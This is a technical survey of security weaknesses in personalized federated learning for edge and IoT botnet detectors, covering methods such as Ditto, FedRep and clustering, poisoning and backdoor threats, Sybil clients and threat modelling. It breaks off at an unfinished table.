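# Security gaps of personalized federated learning on edge and IoT devices

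## How personalized federated learning works on edge devices

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. A central server sends the model to the devices, each device trains it on its own records and returns the changes, and the server combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because photographs and typed messages are good training data that few people want copied to a data centre. In personalized federated learning, the devices still train together, but each ends up with its own version of the model, fitted to its own data. This raises accuracy on the device and changes how much an attack through one participant can affect the others.

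Each participant, called a client, may be a single device, such as a camera or a wristband, or a gateway. A gateway is a small computer that connects a group of sensors to the internet and trains on their behalf. Devices and gateways form the edge of the network, while the server runs in a data centre.

*Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) simulates 100 household and industrial devices that learn to recognize botnet traffic, the traffic of devices that malware has placed under remote control. Ten of these 100 clients take part in each round of training. Each record of network traffic consists of 115 numbers, and a four-layer neural network classifies it as ordinary traffic or one of ten kinds of attack. The researchers divided the data among the clients from N-BaIoT, a public dataset of seven million records of real traffic from only nine commercial devices.

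### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training changes them in small steps so as to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are on the training data. One round goes like this:

1. The server selects some clients at random, here 10 of the 100.
2. It sends them the current common model, $w_t$.
3. Each selected client $k$ trains a copy on its own $n_k$ records, usually for many steps, and arrives at new parameters $w_k$.
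4. The client uploads its update, the difference $\Delta_k = w_k - w_t$. The records stay where they are.
5. The server averages the updates, with more weight for clients that have more records, and adds the result to the common model.

With $S_t$ for the set of selected clients, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S}}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n_{S} = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

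McMahan and colleagues' pseudo-code sums over all clients, selected or not. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sums over only the selected ones, as here, so that the weights add up to one. The difference matters for judging a client's influence. If the ten selected clients hold equal amounts of data, each accounts for a tenth of that round's change, although it is a hundredth of the population. A client takes part in one round out of ten on average, and has about a 12% chance of sitting out twenty rounds in a row.

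The many local steps in item 3 reduce communication. With them, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a scheme in which clients report after every step. Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always work. When they averaged two digit-recognition networks, the result was poor if the networks had started from different random parameters, but better than both networks if they had started from the same ones. This is why every round begins by giving all selected clients the same $w_t$.

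### Uneven data

Data on real devices is "non-IID", meaning that its distribution differs from client to client. A model with a single parameter $w$ is enough to show the harm this causes. Here $w$ is the traffic level that counts as normal, in kilobytes per second. A camera usually sends 10 kilobytes per second and has 300 records, while a thermostat usually sends 2 and has 100. The loss on each device is half the squared difference between $w$ and the device's usual level.

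The common model starts at 6, and both devices train until they fit their own data. The camera's update is +4 and the thermostat's is −4. The server takes the weighted average, 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, and moves the common model to 8. In the next round the updates are +2 and −6, and their weighted average is zero, so training has converged on a value that is wrong for both devices. If a device raises an alarm when traffic exceeds the normal level by more than 3, the alarm starts at 11, and a hijacked thermostat that sends 9 goes unnoticed. With the thermostat's own normal level of 2, the alarm would start at 5 and would detect the hijack.

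In *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021) found that, in the linear case, a single model shared by all clients keeps an error that more data does not remove and that grows with the distance between the clients' ideal parameters. A client that trains alone avoids this error but fits a poor model if it has few records. Every personalization method aims for a compromise between these two approaches.

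Experimenters rarely have data from a hundred real devices, so they split one dataset unevenly among simulated clients. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. They drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Its parameter α controls how uneven the split is, from nearly the same mix for every client when α is large to a single class per client as α approaches zero. With five clients per round, plain averaging fell to around 35% accuracy on very uneven splits, against 86% for a model trained on the pooled data.

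That drop reflects the damage that conflicting updates do to training itself. It doesn't reflect the camera-and-thermostat problem, because Hsu and colleagues tested the common model on an even mix of all ten classes, not on each client's particular needs. Much of the damage was reparable. When the server added momentum, a running memory of past updates, accuracy in the same setting stayed above 75%.

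Values of α are not always directly comparable across experiments. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by class shares that sum to one, whereas *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full α. With ten classes, α = 1 in Hsu's scheme is therefore equivalent to α = 0.1 in the newer one. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) instead divides each class's records among the clients, so the clients also end up with unequal amounts of data. Papers also describe α values differently. *Rethinking LoRA* treats 0.5 as severe, while *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls 0.3 strong and 0.1 extreme.

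Lyu and colleagues set α to 0.1 for the botnet data. If each of the 11 classes gets the full α, two random records from the same client share a class with probability (α + 1)/(11α + 1). This probability is 52% at α = 0.1 and 23% at α = 0.5, compared with 9% for a perfectly even mix. At α = 0.1, a typical client's data is therefore mostly one or two kinds of traffic.

A Dirichlet split varies only how often each class occurs. Ordinary traffic also looks different on the camera than on the thermostat, and an experiment that relies on α alone captures that difference only by accident, if at all.

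### Sharing the whole model

In full model-sharing, clients exchange all the parameters of a common model and each adapts the result. In slightly simplified notation, Qin and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{w,\,v_1,\dots,v_N}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[F_i(v_i) + \lambda\, H(w, v_i)\Big],$$

where $w$ is the common model, $v_i$ is the personalized model of client $i$, $F_i$ is the loss on that client's data, and $H$ measures how far the two models lie apart. The number λ sets how much that distance costs.

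Local fine-tuning is the simplest method of this kind, and it doesn't use the penalty. After the federated rounds end, each client continues training the common model on its own records. How far its model moves from the common one depends on how long the client trains. Lyu and colleagues used one pass through the local data for the botnet task and five for CIFAR-10. Although fine-tuning is crude, Qin and colleagues note that it sometimes outperforms more elaborate methods.

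Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, put the penalty to work. Each client keeps two models and solves

$$\min_{v_k}\ F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w^{*}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $w^{*}$ is the best common model. At λ = 0 the client simply trains alone. As λ grows, its model approaches the common one. For the thermostat, whose own data points to 2 while the common model stands at 8, the solution is (2 + 8λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the personalized level is 5, the alarm starts at 8, and the botnet traffic of 9 sets it off. With λ = 9 the level is 7.4, the alarm starts at 10.4, and the traffic passes.

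In each round of Ditto, a selected client trains a copy of the common model and uploads the update, as in ordinary federated learning. It also trains its personalized model for a few steps, each of which lowers the local loss while the penalty pulls the parameters towards $w_t$. The personalized model never leaves the device, so Ditto adds no communication, but the client needs space for a second model and time to train it.

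The security experiments also use several related methods. Per-FedAvg trains the common model so that clients can adapt it in a few local steps. pFedMe uses a penalty much like Ditto's but updates the common model using the personalized model. In FedALA, each client learns how to mix the new common model with its own previous model before local training.

### Sharing part of the model

In partial model-sharing, some layers are common and the rest stay private. If $s$ stands for the shared part and $p_i$ for the private part of client $i$, the aim becomes

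$$\min_{s,\,p_1,\dots,p_N}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(s, p_i).$$

There is no complete common model any more. The server only ever averages $s$.

FedRep, a method from Collins and colleagues, splits the network just before its last layer. The large front part turns an input into a short list of useful features, and the last layer, the classifier or "head", turns those features into an answer. Clients share the front part, but each keeps its own head private. A selected client receives the current front part, holds it fixed, and trains its head for many steps. Then it holds the head fixed, trains the front part, and uploads only that part. In the linear case that Collins and colleagues analyse, the number of records each client needs is roughly inversely proportional to the number of clients, up to a logarithmic term. A new client can reuse the trained front part and train only a small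 head.

*FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps the batch-normalization layers private and averages everything else. These layers, which many networks contain, rescale the signals inside the network to a standard average and spread. FedBN was designed for data that has the same labels but looks different, such as scans from hospitals with different machines. It can work because rescaling makes different devices' data more alike. For example, if the camera and the thermostat each first subtract their own usual level, ordinary traffic is near zero on both, and they can share one rule ("alarm at 3 above usual"). FedBN adds no setting to tune and hardly any computation. In a network without batch-normalization layers, it is the same as ordinary averaging.

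However, a model that is accurate on its client's own data can be much less accurate on a broader mix of data. Lin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients with α = 0.1 and tested each client's model on data like the client's own and on an even mix of all classes.

| Method | Own data | Even mix | Classes absent from the client's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 44.84% | 45.01% | 42.72% |
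| FedRep | 88.29% | 18.35% | 0% |

FedRep's private heads had learned which classes usually appear and never classified the others correctly. A botnet detector with the same flaw would miss any attack its own device had not yet recorded, and catching such attacks is a large part of a detector's purpose. Lin and colleagues' own method, FedGRC, keeps the features shared and moves each class's reference point towards the local data only as far as the number of local records justifies. It scored 73.81% on local data and 73.05% on the even mix, so the gap between the two is avoidable, but avoiding it lowered local accuracy by about 15 points.

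*PPFL* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls model splitting a dominant strategy in the field and identifies another problem with it. When a client receives a new shared part, its private part is still trained to fit the old one. In pilot tests, accuracy fell by about 10% on average right after the two parts were joined, though longer local training reduced the drop. Final accuracy was 2.75 to 4.37% lower than with full-model averaging. *PPFL* instead makes every parameter a blend of its shared and local values, in a proportion that depends on how the parameter behaved during training. Newer systems may therefore not fit neatly into either category, so assessing one requires checking which parameters the client uploads and what it does with those it receives.

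### Grouping clients and generating their models

If clients fall into natural groups, one model per group may be enough. *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Yin and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that does not require knowing the groups in advance. The server keeps several models and sends all of them to each selected client. The client tests each model on its own data, trains the one with the lowest loss, and returns the result together with its choice. The server then averages the results within each group. Among the hundred devices, cameras might share one model and thermostats another. The method beat its baselines by 5 to 8% on image data built to contain clusters, which is a favourable test. The proofs also require starting models that are already close to the correct ones, but in practice the researchers used random starting models and several attempts.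 In *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026), the server groups clients by similarity before training begins and weights each client by its number of records.

In *Personalized Federated Learning using Hypernetworks*, Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2021) generate each client's personalized model on the server. The server holds a hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs the parameters of another network, and a short list of numbers describing each client. It feeds a client's description into the hypernetwork and sends the resulting model to that client. The client trains the model and returns the change in its parameters, which the server uses to adjust both the hypernetwork and the description. Because the hypernetwork stays on the server, it can be large without adding to the traffic. It can also produce models of different sizes,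 such as one for a phone and a smaller one for a wearable.

The length of the description determines how much the clients' models have in common. In the linear version that Shamsian and colleagues analyse, a one-number description gives all clients the same model up to scale, and a description with as many numbers as there are clients amounts to each client training alone. Unlike in Ditto or FedRep, the server generates each client's whole model, except in a variant that keeps the final classifier local.

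### Conditions at the edge

The memory and communication demands of these methods are harder for a sensor to meet than for a data centre. One of the image networks of McMahan and colleagues has 1,663,370 parameters, which take up about 6.7 megabytes at four bytes each. They assumed upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less, so a single update takes about seven seconds or more. Ditto needs memory for two such models, and clustering with four groups requires downloading about 27 megabytes every round. Training also needs working memory beyond the parameters themselves. A cheap sensor's processor often has less than a megabyte of memory in total, so the gateway does the training. The "personalized" model then fits the mixture of devices behind that gateway rather than any one of them.

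Edge devices are not always available for training. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and only in a few rounds a day. They also note that availability can be correlated with the data, since the phones of American and British English speakers are likely to be plugged in at different hours. Among the hundred devices, a mains-powered camera would be reachable at any time and a wristband only on its charger, so a random choice among the reachable clients would favour cameras. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) also describes clients whose computing power and storage vary. McMahan and colleagues treated clients that never respond or that send corrupted updates as beyond the scope of their work.

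### Deployed systems and laboratory studies

Federated learning has been in everyday use for years, mostly on phones. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google has used it on Android for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions, text selection and suggested replies. Apple has used it to train models for the QuickType keyboard and Siri's speech recognition. Other groups have built systems that connect hospitals or banks. Of these uses, Daly and colleagues describe only Siri's speech recognition as personalized.

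Google's newest system also departs from the round described above. Phones with the Gboard keyboard encrypt their training data and upload it to a server, where secure hardware does the training. Before uploading, the phones can check which programs may read the data. Daly and colleagues give practical reasons for the change as well as privacy ones. Training on the device limited the size of the models, and coordinating large numbers of phones with unpredictable availability was hard. A product labeled "federated learning" may therefore involve no training on the device, so an assessment first has to establish where training takes place.

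The evidence on personalized training for sensors and gateways comes from laboratory experiments. Teraiya (2026), in *Privacy-Utility-Efficiency Trade-Offs in Personalized Federated Learning for Edge Computing*, proposes a shared front part with private heads for industrial devices and tests it on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Lin and colleagues come closer to real conditions by dividing satellite and aerial images from eight sources among 135 clients, ten of which take part in each round, but they ran all 135 on one server with four graphics cards. Such studies are good evidence of how the methods compare under controlled unevenness, but much weaker evidence of how they handle flat batteries, gateways that each represent a dozen sensors, or devices that drop out halfway through a round.

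## Mapping what an attacker can reach

The first step in judging whether the botnet detector is safe is to list its components and who can read each one, who can change it, and who can check it for tampering. The table assumes that clients train on the device or at a gateway and that ordinary encryption protects the connections.

| Component | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who can check it |
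|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The client | The client, and anyone who can send traffic to the device | Only the client |
| Local software | The device maker, and anyone who breaks into the device | The device maker, through updates, and an intruder | The maker or the server, if the hardware can prove which program is running |
| Shared part | The server and every client that receives it | The server directly, and each selected client through its update | The server and the clients, as far as their test data allows |
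| Private part | The client | The client; others only indirectly, through the shared part | Only the client |
| Rule linking personalized and common models | Anyone with a copy of the software | The operator for all clients, and an intruder for the client it controls | Nobody outside the client can confirm that it follows the rule |
| Rule grouping clients | The server, and the clients if they choose their own group | The server; a client can steer the result through what it reports | The server, but only against what clients report |
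| Gateway | Its operator | Its operator and an intruder | The devices know what they sent and the server knows what arrived, but neither knows both |
| Server | Its operator | Its operator and an intruder | Clients can test the model they receive but not how the server computed it |
| Adaptation after deployment | The client | The client, and anyone who can influence its inputs | Only the client, usually without correct labels |

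Only the client can check its training data, the private part of its model and the model's later adaptation, so an intruder who controls the client also controls these checks.

### Devices and gateways

An attacker can affect a camera's training data without breaking into the camera. The detector learns from network traffic, so anyone who can send packets to the device can add records. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists spoofed readings and replayed measurements among the risks for sensors in general.

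Attestation, in which a device proves to a server which program it is running, does not detect bad data. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) reports that poisoning cut a detector's accuracy from 94.2% to 67.8%, and that attestation raised it only to 68.1%. A different way of combining the updates raised it to 91.4%. The poisoning apparently consisted of false labels, which leave the software intact, so the experiment does not show how well attestation works against an attacker who replaces the program.

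A gateway that trains for a dozen sensors stores their records and the private part of their model, and it joins the training round as their single participant. An attacker who breaks into the gateway can therefore read the data, access the private part and act for the sensors in the round. Some gateways also average the updates of the devices behind them and forward only the average. *TIERSECAGG* (2026), a protocol for such two-level systems, treats the device-to-gateway and gateway-to-cloud links as separate trust problems, because a gateway can fabricate its report. The protocol detects or corrects some fabrications, but it can only limit the damage from others.

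Adaptation after deployment keeps the training data open to attack for as long as the device is in use. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies clients that adjust their model to incoming unlabeled data and send the changes back to the server. The attacker controls one client and sees only the common model, yet its poisoned inputs reduce accuracy on other clients. If adaptation stays on the device, the harm stays there too, but it can still be serious. Suppose the camera raises an alarm when its traffic rises 3 kilobytes per second above the usual 10, and keeps updating what counts as usual. Malware that increases traffic by 2 kilobytes per second at a time, and waits for the model to adjust after each increase, never sets off the alarm.

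### The server and its rules

Every selected client can read the shared part and can change it in proportion to the number of records it reports, and the server cannot verify that number. If ten clients hold 100 records each and one of them claims 900, its weight rises from a tenth to a half.

Few platforms guard against this kind of influence by default. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 platforms, of which only three list an averaging rule designed to resist hostile updates. More than half of the industrial platforms lack secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Without it, the server can inspect each update for signs of an attack, but also for traces of the client's data.

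Secure aggregation does not fully protect clients from a dishonest server, because the server still decides who takes part. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a server that manipulates this choice and colludes with some clients. If it selects one victim alongside clients whose updates it knows, it can subtract those updates from the sum to recover the victim's. Grouping clients lets even an honest but curious server learn how each client's data is skewed, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out in *MingledPie* (2025). In the running example, that could reveal which households have cameras. Clients can rarely check the server, though Google's newest Gboard system is a partial exception.

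The rule linking the two models determines how much of a change in the common model reaches each device. In the one-parameter version of Ditto, that share is λ/(1 + λ). If an attacker moves the common traffic level from 8 to 12, the thermostat's own level rises by 2 when λ is 1 and by 3.6 when λ is 9. An operator who chooses λ for accuracy therefore also determines how exposed the clients are.

### What personalization changes

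When all devices use one common model, the server holds that model and can test it. Under Ditto, the server holds the common model $w$ but never receives the personalized models $v_k$. Under FedRep, it holds only the front part of the model, which cannot make predictions without a head. Good test results on the common model therefore do not show that the personalized models are safe. Clustering and hypernetworks are exceptions, because the server holds or generates complete models and can test them before sending them out. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues compare a backdoor in a hypernetwork to one in ordinary federated learning.

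Testing can instead run on the devices, as Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) did with Google's phone keyboard in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*. Each phone split its records by time into a training set and a test set, personalized the model on the training set, compared it with the common model on the test set, and reported only the difference. The best setting raised average next-word accuracy from 16.6% to 19%, but some settings made predictions worse for many users. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a gate on the device that accepts or rejects each personalized model.

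A backdoored model can pass this quality gate because the owner's test records do not contain the trigger, so the model scores as well as a clean one. A compromised client can also report false figures. A few false reports hardly matter among half a million phones, but they could among a hundred devices.

Hostile updates are also harder to recognize. Suppose nine cameras and one thermostat take part in the first round of the earlier example. Each camera sends an update of +4 and the thermostat sends −4. A server that uses the median gets +4 and ignores the thermostat. A hostile client that sends −4 looks exactly like an honest thermostat, but it would stand out if all the honest clients were cameras.

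The spread here comes from the uneven data that led the operator to choose personalization. Unlike Ditto, FedRep can add to it, because its clients train the shared part against different private heads.

Several common filters assume that honest updates lie close together. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) tests filters on uneven data from simulated edge networks, with up to 40% of clients hostile, and finds that standard filters lose accuracy and still miss stealthy attacks. Al-Masri's own filter beats them by up to 42 percentage points. It measures each update's distance from the median but tolerates small deviations. Much of the loss therefore comes from the choice of filter. These results are for the common model, however, so they do not show how well individual thermostats fare.

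It is less clear whether uneven data helps attackers overall. Dang and colleagues cite experiments in which, as the data grew more uneven, some backdoors became less effective but hostile updates became harder to tell from honest ones. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) finds that uneven data opens new ways to poison a model. Both can be true for different attacks, so a test on evenly divided data is weak evidence of whether an attack would do better or worse on uneven data.

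Personalization also gives attackers new rules to manipulate. In the clustering method of Ghosh and colleagues, a hostile client can claim to belong to any group. Tao, Yang and Kulkarni (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, consider the worst case, in which all hostile clients join the smallest group. Even with a median in each group, their proof requires the hostile share of all clients to stay below an eighth of the smallest group's share. If thermostats are the smallest group and make up 10% of the clients, the limit is 1.25%, or one client in a hundred. A real system may tolerate more than the proof allows, but eleven hostile clients in the thermostat group would outnumber ten honest thermostats, even though they would be a small minority if all clients were pooled.

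Hostile clients can harm groups they don't join. *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning* (Vo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that cause the server to put honest clients with different data into the same group. With only 0.1% of clients compromised, about 4% of clients lost accuracy. At worst, the attacks affected 54% of clients, and the largest loss of accuracy was 48%. Two established filters, FLTrust and FLAME, did not stop the attacks.

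Grouping can also isolate attackers. *MUDGUARD* (2022) averages updates only within a group and returns the result only to that group, so poisoned updates cannot hurt honest clients if the grouping correctly separates attackers from them. However, in backdoor experiments, *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (2025) found that several grouping methods failed to separate the affected clients at the start of training, which left the other clients somewhat sensitive to the trigger.

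Systems without a central server have a similar weakness in their weighting rules. In *Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning* (2024), clients choose whom to learn from by similarity and peer ratings. Attackers can fake similarity and inflate one another's ratings. The proposed defence is for each client to check a neighbour's actual answers against its claims before learning from them.

Finally, every participant holds a model similar to the others'. An attacker can disguise botnet traffic until its own detector classifies it as ordinary, then use the same disguise against other devices. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) describes the attacker's knowledge of the victim's detector as complete when all clients share one model, partial under personalization, and slight if each client trains alone. The attacker can prepare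 the disguise on its own device after training ends, so neither the server nor the other clients can detect this during training.

By this measure, personalization improves on a common model. In *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, Fan and Chen (2026) nonetheless call personalized systems more vulnerable to such attacks than centralized ones. The two findings are compatible because the second compares personalization with centralized training, where an attacker doesn't receive a related model merely by taking part.

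### What personalization takes away from the attacker

An attacker who controls one client can directly poison only the parameters that clients share, not the private part of another client's model. A private head that was never trained to respond to a backdoor may not respond to it. The other client also trains its private part on its own data, which contains no trigger, and this training can gradually overwrite a backdoor that arrived through the shared parameters. *Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) identifies both effects as reasons why older backdoor attacks often fail against personalized models, and presents an attack designed to get around them.

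The protection this gives depends on how much of the model the method keeps private and how strongly it ties that part to the common model. The protection disappears if the attacker controls the device, because the attacker can then access the private part.

The assumption that the owner's data is clean also needs checking for a botnet detector. Researchers can label their records because they know when malware was running. Nobody labels a household camera's traffic, so a real system might have to treat all traffic from an initial period as normal. If the camera was already infected, local training would lead the detector to classify the malware's traffic as normal.

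### Gaps with other causes

An operator could remove the gaps above by returning to a single common model, except that uneven data would still hide hostile updates. Other gaps would remain because they come from federated learning itself. The server cannot inspect the training data or confirm how many records a client has, and a client can upload any numbers. Encryption does not prevent this because, as Dang and colleagues note, a secure channel cannot stop a malicious client that has logged in correctly. Tests on the server also depend on the quality of its reference data. In *RIFLE*, Arefijamal, Ahmadlou and colleagues (2026) warn that old reference data can make honest clients look hostile when their surroundings have changed. For example, a camera that has just recorded a new kind of attack could look hostile.

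Edge hardware adds gaps that would exist even if the devices did not train at all:

- An intruder can steal a device, or open one and copy its private part.
- Makers patch devices late or never, so a known flaw stays usable.
- Devices run unattended, and nobody notices one that behaves oddly.
- Weak device identity lets one attacker pose as many clients, known as a Sybil attack.
- Batteries, poor connections and deliberate jamming decide which clients can take part.

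Irregular participation limits attackers as well. If the server selects a tenth of the clients at random each round, the chance that a given client takes part in five particular consecutive rounds is 1 in 100,000. Chen and colleagues found that many laboratory tests ignore this limit and let attackers take part on a fixed schedule, which often overstates the risk. The limit depends on random selection among all clients. If only 40 of 100 devices are reachable at a time and the server still selects ten, a compromised camera that stays reachable because it runs on mains power is picked in a quarter of all rounds instead of a tenth.

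### How the gaps compound

Late patches are more dangerous when the server groups similar clients. Devices of the same model share flaws and are likely to end up in the same group. Suppose ten of the hundred clients are cameras of one model and an attacker takes over eight of them through one unpatched flaw. The attacker controls only 8% of all clients but 80% of the cameras' group, so a filter based on the majority would accept the attacker's updates.

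Grouping clients can also give an attacker more influence when clients are selected at random. Suppose 100 clients include ten honest thermostats and one hostile camera that claims to be a thermostat, and the server randomly selects ten clients for each round. In 37% of the rounds that include the camera, no honest thermostat takes part, so the hostile update alone determines how the thermostats' model changes. A filter that compares updates within the group cannot help in those rounds because it has only one update. Weak device identity makes this worse because fake clients can fill more of the places in each round.

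Other combinations disable several checks. Uneven data makes a hostile update look like an honest one, and secure aggregation may prevent the server from inspecting individual updates. Under Ditto or FedRep, the server cannot test the personalized models either. Only the client's own test remains, and a backdoored model can pass it because the owner's records contain no trigger. Further accuracy tests on the same records would not detect the backdoor.

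Some of the protections also reinforce one another. Fan and colleagues found that on uneven data, honest updates gradually erased a backdoor from the shared model when the server selected compromised clients only rarely. Clean training on the devices then weakened what remained in the personalized models. A compromised camera that is always available reduces this benefit because it shortens the gaps between attacks, so an assessment should use the devices' actual participation records instead of assuming that every client is equally likely to take part.

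## Choosing a threat model for malicious and compromised clients

An operator can use a threat model to turn a list of weak points into tests. The threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and controls, how many clients the attacker holds, whether those clients cooperate, and how often the server selects them. A botnet detector can withstand one poisoned camera but fail against thirty that cooperate, so an operator who has not settled these points cannot tell which published results apply.

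### What the attacker wants

An attacker might have any of five goals with the botnet detector:

- to plant a backdoor, so that the detector works normally but passes botnet traffic that carries a trigger, such as an unusual packet size
- to make the detector less accurate on everything (untargeted poisoning), until owners switch it off or ordinary attacks get through
- to disguise traffic so that a finished detector misses it (evasion), without touching the training
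- to learn private data from updates or models, such as the hours when a household is out
- to free-ride, which means taking the common model and returning made-up updates, in order to save battery or keep data back

Researchers disagree about whether untargeted poisoning or backdoors are the greater danger. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on untargeted poisoning because it affects every client and can go unnoticed for a long time. An operator whose model scores 80% cannot tell that it would have scored 85% without the attack. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Anada and colleagues, 2026) considers backdoors more serious because a loss of accuracy shows up in tests, while a backdoored model scores normally. Personalization weakens that argument, because a server that never receives the personalized models cannot detect a loss of accuracy that affects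 only one type of device, such as thermostats.

Free-riding can turn into sabotage when the clients are competitors. *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) describes a business consortium member that uploads harmful updates while building a better model for itself. It trains one model for its own use, a second to produce the harmful updates and a third to estimate the damage, then combines their outputs. In the experiments, the combined model outperformed the shared model that the other clients received. Every client in a personalized system is supposed to keep its own model, so the attacker's private model would not look unusual. A company's gateway has enough storage and computing time for this attack, but a cheap camera does not.

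### What the attacker controls and knows

A data-only attacker can change what a camera records, but the camera's own software still computes the update. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this restriction with the function max(x, y), whose slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training record can produce a slope of 50, but a full-control attacker can write 50 into the update.

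Papers on backdoors, including one by Qin and colleagues, often call data-only attacks "black-box" and full-control attacks "white-box". Other papers use "black-box" to describe what the attacker knows. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an evasion attacker with complete access to its own model but not to the victim's. A "black-box" result can therefore involve an attacker who only sends packets to a device or one who has complete access to the model on a device.

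Some published attacks require the attacker to have both the common model, which every selected client receives, and the honest clients' updates from the same round. Chen and colleagues reject the second requirement as impractical because an attacker who waits for the slowest honest client risks missing its own upload deadline.

Keeping the server's filter secret offers little protection. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) gave each attacker only its own data, its own training code and the common models it had received, and the attack still got past eight defences. It is safer to assume, as Shejwalkar and colleagues do, that the attacker knows the filter.

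Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two combinations of attacker control and knowledge practical for untargeted poisoning. The first is a data-only attacker who cannot see the model and poisons the data once, before training starts. The second is a full-control attacker who sees the model and adapts their updates from round to round. They rule out a data-only attacker who can see the model, because in a large system the attacker would have to break into many devices to see a recent version in most rounds.

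That reasoning does not apply to a hundred household devices. An attacker who buys and opens one camera receives a new common model every ten rounds on average. The attacker can use that model to design traffic and send it to the other 99 devices without breaking into any of them. Small edge systems therefore need a test with one client that the attacker fully controls and poisoned data on many others.

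### Malicious clients, compromised clients and Sybils

Hostile clients differ in how they join the system, and this determines which evidence and which defences are useful.

| | Malicious client | Compromised client | Sybil |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it joins | Its operator enrols a device in order to attack | An attacker takes over an honest owner's device | One attacker registers many false identities |
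| Training data | Real | Real, and belonging to the victim | None, copied or synthetic |
| What limits the number | The price of a device | How many devices share a flaw, and how fast owners patch it | How easily the server accepts new clients |
| Evidence to look for | Many devices with one buyer or account | Old firmware, malware reports, a sudden change in a client's behaviour | Bursts of registrations, identities that share hardware or a network address |
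| Main defence | A cap on each client's weight, and a server filter | Patching, proof of which software is running, and cleaning | Proof that each identity belongs to a separate device |

Patching does not stop a malicious client, whose owner wants it to attack, and a compromised client still passes identity checks because it is the device it claims to be.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compared the cost of compromised and fake clients in *Fake or Compromised?*. They assumed that control of a botnet device costs $1 and that one device in 100 runs the target application. An attacker who wants 200 compromised clients must then buy control of 20,000 devices for $20,000, while 251 fake clients cost $251. They tested both types on ten-class image recognition with 1,000 original clients and a server that takes the median of the updates. When a fifth of all clients were hostile, the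 compromised clients cut accuracy to 10.61%, about the level of guessing. The fake clients, which had no real data, cut it to 32.78%.

A mixed attack was nearly as damaging as the expensive one. The attacker compromised a single client, used its images to generate synthetic ones, and gave them to 249 fake clients. The attack cost $250 and reduced accuracy to 13.29%. An operator who has ruled out mass break-ins but accepts new clients freely is therefore still vulnerable to this attack.

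The price gap depends on the assumption that only one infected device in 100 runs the application. If a camera maker builds federated learning into every unit, each infected camera of that make is already a client, and 200 compromised clients cost $200 instead of $20,000.

### Curious clients and curious servers

A curious client or server follows the rules of training but tries to learn other people's data from what it receives. It doesn't alter the updates or the accuracy, so a filter for hostile updates cannot catch it, and the operator can only limit what the client or server receives.

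A curious server sees every client's update unless secure aggregation hides it, whereas a curious client usually sees only successive versions of the common model. But if only one other client takes part in a round and the curious client knows both aggregation weights, it can recover the other client's update by the same subtraction that a dishonest server can use.

A threat model should also specify who runs each server. *DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for industrial devices that assumes up to half of the clients are malicious and that curious clients may work together. Each device splits its update into two masked shares and sends one to each of two servers, which the scheme assumes do not cooperate. The shares add up to the original update, so a company that runs both servers can recover the updates the scheme is meant to hide.

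### Selection and cooperation

Suppose the server selects $n$ of $N$ clients at random, and $m$ of the $N$ are hostile. The probability that a round includes at least one hostile client is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

The last column below gives hostile clients' average share of participants in rounds that include at least one hostile client. If all clients have equal amounts of data, this is also their average share of the aggregation weight in those rounds.

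| Clients | Hostile | Selected per round | Rounds with a hostile client | Hostile share of those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
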